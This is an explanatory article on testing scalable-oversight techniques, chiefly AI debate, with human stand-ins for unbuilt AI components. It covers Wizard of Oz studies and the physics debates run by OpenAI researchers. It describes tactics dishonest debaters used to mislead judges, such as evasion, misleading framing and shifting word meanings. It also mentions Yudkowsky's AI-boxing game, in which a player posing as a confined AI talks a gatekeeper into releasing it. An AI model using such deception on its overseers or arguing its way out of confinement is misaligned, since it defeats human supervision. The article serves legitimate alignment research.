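# Human stand-ins for unbuilt AI components in tests of alignment techniques

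## Testing an alignment technique before its parts exist

An alignment technique is a procedure for making an AI system reliably do what people want. Some techniques need a part that nobody can yet build, such as an AI debater that knows more than any person. Researchers have tested these techniques by using a person, or an existing model or tool, in place of the missing part. The part that the finished technique needs is its *target component*, and whoever or whatever fills that role in an experiment is a *stand-in*. The experiment's result is a fact about the stand-in, and whether it also holds for the target component is the question of *transfer*.

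### Why supervision gets harder

The simplest way to teach a machine what people want is to ask them. In *training from human feedback*, people answer many questions about whether an action or outcome is better or worse, and a machine-learning model learns to predict their answers. Further training pushes the AI system towards behaviour that this model scores highly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) cites successes with this method in Atari games, simple robotics tasks and gridworlds (toy environments laid out on a grid).

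The quality of people's answers limits how well the method works. Most respondents do not know enough medicine and law to judge whether a particular injury amounts to malpractice. Designing the best transit system for a city takes more computation than a person can do. People also bring biases to questions they are otherwise competent to answer.

Irving and Askell expected AI systems' work to become harder to judge as the systems improve. More capable systems take on more consequential work, such as in medicine or public policy, and judging that work takes more reasoning. They may also give answers that sound right but contain errors a reviewer does not notice, even without any intent to deceive. A system trained on human judgments may have no standard of truth other than what people rate best, so training does not remove errors that people reliably miss.

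*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Someone who would never have found the flaw in a proof alone may still recognise it once another person points to the line. Much of the field consists of ways to supply that kind of help without having to trust the helper. The hard case is supervising an *AGI-level system*, one that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, because the supervisor would know less than the system about almost every subject.

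In *debate*, two AI debaters defend opposing answers to a question, and a less informed *judge* reads the exchange and picks one. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards only winning. Irving and Askell hypothesize that true and useful answers are the best way to convince a human judge, since the other debater is ready to attack anything false, but this hypothesis could easily be false.

Debate began as a modification of *iterated amplification*, which has no opponent. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes those to a model and combines the replies into an answer that is ideally better than either could have given alone. Developers train a new model to produce the combined answers directly, then repeat the process with that stronger model. The scheme works only if hard questions can be split into parts that somebody can answer without seeing the whole. By 2019 the research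 organisation Ought was imitating amplification with teams of people, who split up the questions and combined the answers by hand.

### The parts of a debate

Irving and Askell give the example of an AI assistant that helps people choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, the Alaska debater has nothing to add, and Bali wins. The user, who is the judge, can decide without knowing anything about passport processing beforehand, as long as they can weigh the point once a debater raises it.

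The exchange left out a great deal, including the cost of the trip and the weather in Alaska in January. It can still be trusted if the debaters are skilled, because they can predict which lines of argument will win and will choose those. If the Alaska debater's best line fails, that is evidence that the other lines would have failed too. This evidence is much weaker when debaters predict badly, since they may have overlooked the argument that mattered.

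The game has four parts. For questions in ordinary language, two of them were missing in 2019.

| Part | In the finished technique | State in 2019 | In an all-human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One with no other source of truth | Available, but nobody could score the outcome | One whose answer the experimenters know |
| Two debaters | AI systems that know more than the judge | Missing | Two people, one of whom argues for a false answer |
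| Judge | A person | Available | A person who does not know the answer |
| Training loop | Repeated play from which the debaters learn whatever wins | Missing, for want of debaters to train | Practice games, and selection of people who win often |

Debate is meant for questions that developers cannot settle in another way, since if they could, they might as well train on the answers directly. Tests of debate have to use different questions, because an experimenter who does not know the right answer cannot tell whether the right debater won. The test questions have a *ground truth*, a correct answer that the experimenters know and withhold from the judge.

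The training loop is the part that people replace least well. Irving and Askell wanted to learn whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Two debaters picked at random cannot settle that, because an honest person may beat a clumsy liar and still lose to a practised one. Letting people practise and keeping the frequent winners partly solves this, but a better strategy may exist that none of them tried.

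### People in place of the machines

Debate could fail because machine learning does not produce good debaters, or because people are poor judges of good debaters. Irving and Askell saw that researchers could study the second problem before solving the first. AI safety research at the time was often confined to video games, robotics and gridworlds, where a judge's prejudices may never show. Those prejudices may show only when people argue in natural language about something that involves their values, and AI systems could not yet hold such an argument. Irving and Askell therefore proposed keeping the human judge and replacing the AI debaters with two people, which makes the test a social science experiment that requires no expertise in machine learning. Once machines could debate well enough, they would replace the human debaters, and researchers would apply what they had learned.

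The judge deserved this attention because debate may amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. If a judge drops a bias when somebody points it out, honest debaters can win by doing so. But a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will make them do it more. Irving and Askell offered the intuition that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, but they did not know which side people fall on.

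In OpenAI's announcement of the paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), its two authors say they expect lessons from experiments with people to transfer to machine learning. They are more guarded in the paper itself, where they call generalisation from human debaters to future AI systems "a hard ask". By then they had tried a few informal debates with colleagues at OpenAI, which they offered as illustrations rather than data.

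They described replacing the machine with a person as a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Unlike the usual technique, theirs would not keep the replacement secret.

### The Wizard of Oz technique

In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a hidden person, the wizard, does the work of a machine that does not exist yet, while a participant uses what looks like a working system. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) traces the method to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tried out a self-service airline ticket machine. A human operator handled the machine's interaction with the booking system, according to *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014). J. F. Kelley named the method in 1983 after the fake wizard behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's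 novel.

In the best-known early case, *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983) tested whether people could write letters with a machine that recognised speech imperfectly. No reliable machine of this kind existed yet, so a typist in an adjacent room stood in for it. Participants spoke into a microphone, and the typist's transcription appeared on a screen in front of them, with a row of X's replacing any word outside a fixed dictionary. Some participants dictated in isolated words and others in consecutive speech. The simulated vocabulary was 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited. The results suggested that some versions, even on first use, could be at least as good as handwriting or conventional dictation.

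Gould and colleagues measured how well people could work with a speech recogniser of a given quality, without advancing speech recognition itself. They could do this because they controlled the simulated recogniser's quality. The typist understood far more words than the planned machine would, and the dictionary limited the typist to the intended level. Human debaters present the reverse problem, because the target component is more capable than the person standing in for it, and restricting a person can't supply the missing ability.

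The typist may have been slower than the machine they were standing in for. *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, a partial replication, used a machine shorthand system instead of an ordinary keyboard.

Kelley gradually replaced the human stand-in in his own project, a calendar program that took instructions in everyday English. In the first run, as Pettersson and Wik recount, the experimenter simulated the whole system. In the second run, fifteen participants used a partly built program, and the experimenter stepped in only to keep the conversation going. Each session supplied new words for the program's dictionaries, so the experimenter stepped in less and less, and eventually not at all. Six more participants then tested the program without the experimenter's help. An experimenter needs that last step to learn whether the earlier results transferred, and Kelley could take it within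 a single project.

### When a simulation is worth running

Fraser and Gilbert's *Simulating speech systems* (1991) reviews the technique, gives a partial taxonomy of simulations, and discusses the variables and confounding factors in simulating speech systems. The 1997 EAGLES handbook on spoken language systems cites their survey and, in a section called *Design by simulation*, sets out three conditions that a useful simulation must meet.

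One requirement for using a human stand-in is that a person can imitate the machine realistically. If the future system will search a large database for every reply, an unassisted person can't stand in for it, because nobody can do that search in a realistic time.

Another requirement is a detailed specification of how the future system will behave, often more detailed than its builders would need. Errors are especially hard to imitate. To simulate a speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right, the wizard (the human stand-in) would have to fail at random on the other 5%, including words heard perfectly well. According to the handbook, this is almost impossible for a person, although software can insert the errors if the wizard types fast enough. The requirement can also be circular, because designers often run the simulation to arrive at the specification. The handbook's solution is to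 work in phases. The wizard at first behaves more or less as an ordinary person would, and the designers use what they learn to constrain the wizard in the next phase. Two or three phases are usually enough.

A simulation without such constraints can go smoothly and still mislead. In 1975 Malhotra let participants question a "perfect" English-language system for supporting managers, and wrote the answers himself, using a database and his own knowledge. Few participants realised that a person was answering. But nobody was likely to build a perfect system, as Pettersson and Wik observe, and people adjust their habits to the system they have.

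The remaining condition is that participants believe they are using a machine. This is easy when the wizard communicates through text on a screen. With speech, the experimenter has to disguise the wizard's voice. In either case, the wizard must avoid using knowledge that a computer would lack. Of the 20 researchers and designers whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed, nine complained that the wizard caused delays and seven that the wizard was hard to hide. Some also raised ethical concerns about deceiving participants.

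In all-human debates, the judge knows that people are playing the machines, so these tests drop both the deception and the condition that participants believe they are dealing with a machine. There is some evidence that this belief matters. *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) compared 100 real flight enquiries between people with 100 enquiries to a simulated system. Callers to the simulated system were not told what kind of service it was, but concluded that they were talking to a computer. Their dialogues differed significantly from the human ones, mostly in ways that made them easier for a computer to analyse.

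Participants can know that a person is playing the machine without ruining the experiment. In 1993 Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander asked people to teach repetitive tasks to a software agent called Turvy, and the participants knew it was played by a human "wizard", who spoke in clipped sentences with a mechanical intonation. According to the experimenters, whom Pettersson and Wik quote, participants soon went along with the fiction, speaking more curtly to Turvy than to the human facilitator and referring to Turvy and the wizard as separate entities. But the wizard was following a formal model of the agent and taking care to sound like one. A human debater who hesitates over a lie gives the judge a clue that an AI debater might never give, so Irving and Askell considered showing judges only finished transcripts.

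The conditions about imitation and specification are harder to waive. No person can imitate a debater that knows more than every person, and nobody has a specification of such a debater. But experimenters can reproduce the difference in knowledge between debater and judge by choosing debaters who know something the judge does not.

### Three kinds of substitution

Experiments on alignment techniques make three kinds of substitution, and one experiment may make more than one. Irving and Askell's proposal centres on using people in place of future models. Human debaters are one example, and Ought's question-answering teams are another. Such experiments can show how a procedure works when people follow it and where judges go wrong. They provide less evidence about how the procedure would work with models far more capable than any human.

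Experimenters can also have a less expert person stand in for a future supervisor who is out of their depth, as even the best specialist might be with an AGI-level system. They can't build such a system for a test, so they use a less capable supervisor instead. Irving and Askell suggested having two experts in a field debate before a layperson. *Sandwiching* applies the same idea to an existing model: non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are at some task, and experts score the result afterwards. The supervisors and the model are real, and only the gap between them is simulated. This approach rests on the large assumption that a layperson facing an expert is in much the same position as an expert facing something that no expert understands. In the situation being simulated, there would also be no experts able to score the result.

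The last substitution is the reverse, putting an existing model in the place of a person, for instance as the judge of a debate. Roboticists call this "Oz of Wizard". In *The Oz of Wizard*, Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009) write the behaviour of a human-robot system as *b = f(r, h, e)*, a function of the robots, the humans and their environment. A Wizard of Oz study simulates *r* to learn about *h*, and an Oz of Wizard study does the opposite. Their example is a robot hand whose grip needs testing over thousands of handshakes, far too many to run with human volunteers. They accept a crude model of the human when a precise one is hard to obtain and real participants would face high risk or impossible logistics, and they add that the risk of error depends directly on how well the experimenters have simulated the human.

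A model judge is also attractive because it can read thousands of debates cheaply. But the 2019 proposal set out to learn whether people judge well enough, and using a model judge removes the people from the test. Such a test can still reveal a good deal about how the debaters behave. Steinfeld and colleagues reserve their lowest rating for studies that simulate both sides of an interaction, and they place a heavier burden of proof on researchers who run them. A debate between two of today's models before a third comes close to that case if the aim is to learn how people would judge future debaters.

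## The argument from a human's result to a machine's

A debate between people can provide evidence about future AI systems because payment influences people somewhat as training influences a model. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine hiring a physicist to answer questions and basing the fee on how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers, since the layperson can't tell. Rewarding an AI system for answers that look good to people would likewise work badly once the system had superhuman knowledge of physics, even if it worked well for the models of the time.

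In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team that included Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people to look for a way for non-experts to reliably reward human experts for helpful answers. If the team found one, developers could use something similar to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot evaluate directly. If non-experts could not get honest answers from human experts, that would suggest that models with superhuman expertise will also be hard to train on open-ended tasks.

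A weakness of the comparison is that physicists care about more than the fee. Many would answer honestly even if a scheme paid them to lie, whereas training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A bad incentive scheme could therefore look harmless when researchers test it on people. The comparison holds only if the participants pursue the reward as hard as training would push a model to. In a debate, this means that whoever defends the false answer has to seriously try to deceive the judge.

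### The steps of the inference

Suppose that judges in an all-human experiment usually pick the right answer. Several premises lie between that result and the conclusion that debate will work with AI debaters:

1. The judges' success was real, and not a matter of luck or of a mistaken answer key.
2. The judges succeeded because the honest debaters had better arguments, and not because of some quirk of the questions or of human debaters.
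3. The human debaters did not overlook a dishonest strategy that would have fooled the judges much more often.
4. AI debaters will not find a dishonest strategy much better than any that a person could find.
5. The questions that people put to AI debaters will resemble the test questions closely enough for judges to do as well on them.
6. Training will steer AI debaters towards whichever strategy wins.

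An argument from failure needs similar premises about the honest debater. The judges must have failed even though that debater argued well, and an AI debater must be unable to find the explanation that the human missed.

An experiment that includes no model cannot show where training will lead. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. This makes judging easier, because the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on and can decide the debate against anyone whom the evidence shows to be lying. But they worried that two AI debaters early in training might both be somewhat dishonest. If judges reliably reward complete honesty but do not reliably prefer a small lie to a large one, a debater gains nothing by becoming slightly more honest. It might then never learn the honest strategy, even though that strategy would win.

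### Nine criteria for a test question

The debate's topic largely determines whether judges succeeded for the right reason. Irving and Askell list nine criteria for choosing the task, each of which guards against a mistaken conclusion.

| Criterion | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | Debate found the truth, when it only produced a winner |
| The false answer is plausible | Judges are good at spotting lies, when nobody would have believed this one |
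| The debaters know more than the judge | Debate helped, when the judge could have answered alone |
| A complete argument would not fit within the debate | The exchange exposed the truth, when one side simply wrote out a proof |
| The judge can check some facts | Debate fails, when the judge had nothing to go on |
| Liars give no "tells" | Honest arguments win, when the judge noticed a hesitant liar |
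| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | One format is better than another, when chance produced the difference |
| The task involves known biases (optional) | Judges set their prejudices aside, when nothing provoked them |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | Debate works for science or ethics, when it works for puzzles |

Most of these guard against a false success, which was Irving and Askell's main worry, but the requirement of checkable facts guards against a false failure. If two debaters see a coin land and the judge does not, the judge can only guess which debater is telling the truth, and those guesses are not evidence of how well debate works elsewhere.

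Even a known answer can be less certain than it looks. Barnes and colleagues used tricky physics problems, and while constructing the dishonest arguments for several that had seemed promising, they noticed that the questions were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. A judge who sided with the "liar" on such a question would count as a failure without having made a mistake.

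The clearest case is the ban on tells, the signs that give away a human liar, such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to construct a plausible lie. Irving and Askell had built a prototype game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One argues for the true animal and the other for the false one. They can say anything and can draw rectangles to show where they claim an ear or a nose is, but the judge sees only the rectangles. At the end each debater may reveal one pixel, the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie.

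The honest player can force the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel exposes the lie. The honest player won most of the informal games, and the task meets many of the criteria. For example, the supply of pictures is endless, and either animal is plausible to someone who sees only a pixel or two.

The judge can ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player reads them off, while a human liar may struggle to invent a consistent animal at that speed. An AI debater might invent details as quickly as it reports real ones. Irving and Askell could not tell whether their honest players' record was a real result or an artefact of such human limitations, and they were wary of running a full experiment without designing it more carefully.

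The criteria also conflict. Experimenters need questions easy enough to have a known answer and hard enough for a false answer to be plausible. Realistic subjects require experts, and experts outside fields such as law, politics and philosophy may have no training in constructing a coherent but misleading story. Irving and Askell propose running many experiments that each meet some of the criteria. They concede that this takes longer and could miss problems that appear only when several conditions hold at once.

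### The best honest player against the worst liar

A well-chosen question still does not rule out a better liar whom nobody recruited. It helps to write this down. Fix the judge, the questions and the rules of the debate. Let *h* be a strategy for the honest debater and *d* a strategy for the dishonest one, and let *A(h, d)* be the judge's accuracy when the two meet, meaning the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. The technique depends on this quantity:

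*V* = max over *h* of min over *d* of *A(h, d)*

*V* is the highest accuracy that any honest strategy achieves against the lie that does it the most damage. Experimenters measure *A(h, d)* for the one pair of strategies that their debaters happened to use, not *V*.

The invented numbers below show how far apart the two can be.

| Honest strategy | Against a clumsy lie | Against a practised lie | Against a lie no person has thought of |
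|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Questions that pin the liar down | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Experimenters who recruit plain explainers and clumsy liars will report an accuracy of 0.90. With the same explainers and practised liars, they will report 0.40. The true value of *V* among strategies available to people is 0.80, because an honest debater who asks the right questions does at least that well against either lie. The 0.90 is partly due to weak liars, and the 0.40 is due to weak honest debaters. Once a machine finds the lie in the last column, *V* falls to 0.50, the accuracy a judge would get by tossing a coin.

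Showing that *V* is high requires an honest strategy that holds up against every dishonest one, while a single dishonest strategy that beats every honest one is enough to show that it is low. Barnes and colleagues had nearly the same two goals. A positive result would be a debate format that works reliably on the hardest questions and against the most devious dishonest strategies they could devise. A negative result would ideally be a precise problem showing why debate is impossible for some class of questions, but it might be just a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins.

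How high *V* has to be depends on its purpose. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater who wants to win should be honest, and in principle that is all training requires. Barnes and colleagues nevertheless aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and a high target was also quicker to check than a small statistical difference from a baseline. A high target also leaves room for dishonest debaters more skilled than those tested, against whom an accuracy of 55% could easily fall below half.

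Experimenters can bring their measurement closer to *V* by helping the dishonest debater. In one of the team's formats, debaters raise objections to each other's arguments, and the next round examines a single disputed objection. The rules did not specify how to pick it, so Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose. If a format seemed to work, they planned to test it with harder questions and outside testers, and perhaps to offer a bounty to anyone who could break it.

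This kind of work addresses the strategies that human debaters overlooked, but it can't rule out strategies beyond any person's ability. Barnes and colleagues write in their main text that a positive result "yields a mechanism that we can use to train superhuman ML systems". They are less confident in a footnote, where they say they might well remain uncertain whether it would generalise to superhuman debaters, and call becoming confident about that a very hard problem.

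The honest debater would also be superhuman, so greater ability would not necessarily favour the liar. A stronger honest debater might find the flaw in a lie that no person could have answered. It might also know that an argument has a flaw but be unable to find it because the argument is too long. Experiments with people do not settle which effect is larger, because neither debater in them is superhuman.

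### Whether a failure tells more than a success

Irving and Askell thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, and so more valuable. They expected alignment to be harder with more advanced systems, so a technique that fails with people is unlikely to do better later. An early failure also leaves time to switch to another technique, or for policymakers to slow down dangerous development.

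Successes and failures look more alike when written in terms of *A(h, d)*, because half of each result carries over to AI debaters. A success shows that some honest strategy works, and an AI debater could use it too but may face a better lie. After a failure, researchers know of a lie that works, and an AI debater could tell it too, but its opponent may have a better reply.

One of Irving and Askell's informal debates shows how a failure can depend on the honest player. The question came from theoretical computer science, and they kept the judge's part in the debate to a minimum to avoid tells. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the misunderstanding, though it would have been easy to do so. In a later debate on another question, one judge could interrupt throughout and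 several others read the finished transcript, and all of them identified the honest debater. Two debates on different questions prove little, but the failure in the first is plainly better evidence about the set-up than about whether people can judge.

The case for trusting failures more therefore rests on the likelihood that people fall further short of the best possible lie than of the best possible honest argument. Many have little practice at sustained deception or no inclination for it, and unintended signs that they are lying put them at a further disadvantage. If the liar still wins, the honest side has lost despite having the advantage.

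The point is clearest in tests that have no honest player. A commenter on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the all-human debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI boxing" experiments. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, played an AI confined to a box and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. He wanted to show that confinement in general was not safe enough, rather than to find the best kind of box. If a person can talk their way out, a more persuasive system presumably can too. There is no honest debater whose improvement might change the result, although a more stubborn gatekeeper might change it.

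Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how the asymmetry arises. All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a researcher gives a technique a 0.5 chance of working with AGI-level systems, and then tests it with people. A technique that will work passes the test with probability 0.9. One that will not work still passes with probability 0.6, because human liars are weak. After a pass, the researcher's belief is

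(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

and after a failure it is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.2

A pass moves the belief by 0.1 and a failure moves it by 0.3. A failure is therefore more informative, but the researcher should expect one only a quarter of the time.

Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption | Chance of passing if the technique will work | Chance of passing if it will not | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
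|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak human liars | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Well-practised human liars | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Weak honest debaters, strong liars | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Better liars make both results more informative, so they are worth spending money to find. The asymmetry is reversed in the last row. If the honest debaters are the ones who fall short, perhaps because they have to explain unfamiliar physics in a few hundred characters, then a good technique often fails the test, and a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Whether failures are more trustworthy than passes therefore depends on which side the experiment handicapped.

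Repeating the test with equally unpractised liars provides less evidence than independent tests would, because a technique that passes the first test only because the liars lied badly is likely to pass the rest for the same reason. With the numbers in the first row, five independent passes would raise the belief from 0.5 to about 0.88, so five passes against such liars should raise it less.

### Whether comparisons carry over better

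Irving and Askell did not expect to certify a debate format outright, because a finding that one format leads to the truth with 90% confidence might hold for simple tasks and fail later. They had more hope for relative results, in which one format is reliably better than another. Even if both formats do worse with AI debaters, developers would know which to use.

Tests with human stand-ins can rank formats correctly when the errors cancel. If weak liars add ten percentage points to the accuracy of each of two formats, the difference between them stays the same. The ranking is unreliable when the stand-ins' weaknesses help one format more than the other. In the picture game, for example, a format in which the judge demands 15 seconds of rapid description would probably beat one without that rule as long as people did the lying. With AI debaters, the advantage could disappear, and the time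 spent on the description might have been better used.

In a discussion of *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a LessWrong commenter argued that advanced AI systems are likely to have a very different mix of abilities from people, so the best debate structure for people may not be the best one for machines.

A comparison that uses human stand-ins can also underrate a format that suits machines. Barnes and colleagues devised a kind of cross-examination in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew how the argument would go. Because people can't be copied, the team's substitute for human debaters was to replay the debate from an earlier point, which requires some good faith from both players. Another option, which the team had not tried, was to have a teammate who had left the room answer in the debater's place. If cross-examination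 did badly among people, the cause might be the substitute rather than the format.

Comparisons between judges avoid some of this trouble. If trained judges do better than untrained ones, or groups better than individuals, the difference concerns the judging, which people will still do in the finished version. Irving and Askell relied on this when they argued that humans will stay the same even if the algorithms change. But training that protects a judge from human liars may not protect against the lies that machines learn to produce.

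Irving and Askell meant the rankings only to narrow the range of formats for later tests on machines. A wrong ranking could still remove the format that machines would have used best. It therefore seems sensible to drop a format only when researchers understand why it failed and expect it to fail for the same reason with AI debaters.

The commenter accepted that such results are better than none if resources are plentiful and tests on actual AI systems can safely settle the remaining uncertainty. But the commenter wanted to hear more about why those tests would be safe to run and to rely on. If they are not, researchers have to narrow the choice beforehand much further than experiments with people allow. The commenter suggested that strong theory might do this, with the human experiments as an additional check.

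## Early debates between people and the problems they exposed

Researchers at OpenAI began trying out debates between people in 2018, first as informal games among colleagues. By late 2019 they were working with hired debaters on physics questions. They mostly looked for ways a liar could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and ran more debates. They spent little time measuring how often judges were right.

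### From single pixels to quantum computing

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced both debate and the cat-or-dog game in *AI safety via debate*. Debate rests on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the game, the debaters saw a picture that the judge could not see, which the researchers described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They also chose at random which debater had to lie, because two people given the choice might both be honest.

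Suppose the picture shows a cat. The honest player marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar can't agree and says it is a blade of grass with a dog playing behind it. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each reply commits the liar to more claims about the picture, until the two players disagree about a pixel that one of them can reveal.

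The limit of one pixel each restricts the players less than it seems to. If one player misstates a pixel's colour and the other knows it, the other can win at once by revealing the pixel. A player who declines to do so has in effect admitted that the statement is true. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" against players who knew the game, but left formal tests to later work.

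"AI Safety via Debate" reported a formal test without people. An image classifier took the judge's place and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two search programs took turns choosing them, one supporting the true digit and the other a false one, the classifier picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. The experiment involved no language, so it could not show how people respond to an argument.

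In a debate about science, the debaters can't settle the question by revealing pixels of an image. The informal debate in which the lay judge chose the liar was about whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The debaters could point to part of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question, and the definition didn't help a judge who had misunderstood the question.

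The debate in which the judge could interrupt was about how quickly a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. Both debaters knew the subject and privately agreed on the answer. The honest one said the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the liar said it grows only with the square of that number. Each could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false.

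The liar described an algorithm, and the honest debater asked for the exact operation it performed at each step. The honest debater then quoted the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, and showed that the liar's operation broke it. The liar replied that a measurement after each step restored the total. The honest debater answered that the rule must also hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its 3,000-word limit. The exchange had reduced a question about quantum algorithms to whether some numbers add up to 1, which a layperson can follow.

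That worked because the liar answered when asked for the operation. In the physics debates that followed, liars found they did better by not answering.

### Physics questions and evasive liars

For their 2019 debates, Barnes and colleagues took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics and mislead most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water.

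The team chose questions that their debaters understood thoroughly and that attentive judges often got wrong. They also wanted questions that involved several lines of reasoning, so that no single remark could settle the answer. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation for the behavior that videos clearly showed. Without an explanation, a debater would have no argument to defend.

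At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to have workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judge the debates from transcripts, and to compare their accuracy with two baselines. The first was the judges' accuracy before reading anything. The second, which was harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation for either the right or the wrong answer.

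The team worried that these workers were rushing, so they switched to very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still did not work reliably, so careless judging could not be the whole explanation, and the team turned to the rules. They set their target of more than 90% correct judgments within ten minutes. They repeatedly ran debates, described precisely what had gone wrong, changed the rules to prevent it, and checked that people could still follow the new rules.

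The most common problem was evasion. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had varying density. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand what "varying" meant and asking another question. The judge had trouble keeping track of which points each side had answered. In many debates, the two people ended up repeating their best arguments in slightly different words.

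Reading more closely would not have helped the judge, as Barnes explained in April 2021 on AXRP, a podcast in which Daniel Filan interviews AI safety researchers. A layperson listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake does not know which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so the rules have to make use of their knowledge.

Liars also gained an advantage by framing the problem. A liar would break it down in a misleading way, then make a series of true statements that led, within that framing, to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they only attacked the liar's argument than when they also presented their own.

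The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time. Each debater supported an answer with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then wrote objections to the other's claims. A debater could concede or challenge each objection to their own claims. The next round dealt with only one challenged objection, and the debate continued this way to a fixed depth. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round, which by then should have concerned a very small point.

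### The iceberg and cross-examination

Once a debate had narrowed to a single claim, the exact wording of that claim could decide it. One liar argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water in the tub spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air inside it, or the ice alone:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would that make the water spill over? |
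|---|---|---|
| Ice and air together | No | Yes |
| Ice alone | Yes | No |

One step of the argument fails under either meaning, but each round of the debate examined only one step. The liar could therefore claim to have meant the ice alone when the honest debater disputed the increase in displacement, and the ice and the air when the honest debater disputed the spill. To expose the switch, the honest debater had to explain how the liar had used the word in a different round, in very few characters, to a judge who was new to the subject. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. Judges couldn't just penalise vagueness, because honest debaters can't define every term in 250 characters either.

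Barnes told Filan that she first considered having debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. That was unworkable because a debate can go in too many directions. A colleague, Chelsea Voss, suggested cross-examining an earlier copy of the debater instead.

An AI debater is a program, so developers can save a copy of it when it makes a statement. An honest opponent can later ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and show the judge two conflicting answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

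Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Irving and colleagues had proved that two ideal debaters can lead a judge with limited computing time to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and colleagues extended the result to NEXP by adding cross-examination. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long even to check. Both proofs assume the debaters have unlimited computing power.

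### Substitutes for a copy

Barnes told Filan that her participants "pretend to be the models". Nobody can save a copy of a person to question later, as they could with a model, so her team devised two substitutes.

One method was to backtrack. If a debater gives an unexpected answer under cross-examination, the debate returns to the round in which they made the original statement. They confirm what they meant, and the opponent may choose different moves from there. A debate that ends without another such surprise is equivalent to one in which both players had committed themselves at the start. But a losing player could ask to go back repeatedly, so the method depends on good faith. The team thought they could reasonably ask for this because they were imitating a rule that would bind machines even without good faith.

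The other substitute was to use teams of two, with one member of each team leaving the room before the debate begins. If a debater suspects an opponent of changing their story, the opponent's partner comes back, reads the debate only as far as the original statement, and answers the same question. The suspicious debater's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who wrote which. If this partner correctly guesses which answer the opponent's partner wrote, the suspicious debater's team wins. Debaters can guard against such challenges by writing clear notes at the start about what they mean.

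The team had not tested this method when they published it, and a commenter soon pointed out a weakness. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so a debating team that expects to lose before the judge should call a challenge at once. Human partners may also disagree innocently, since two honest physicists can read an obscure question differently, whereas a saved copy is the same debater.

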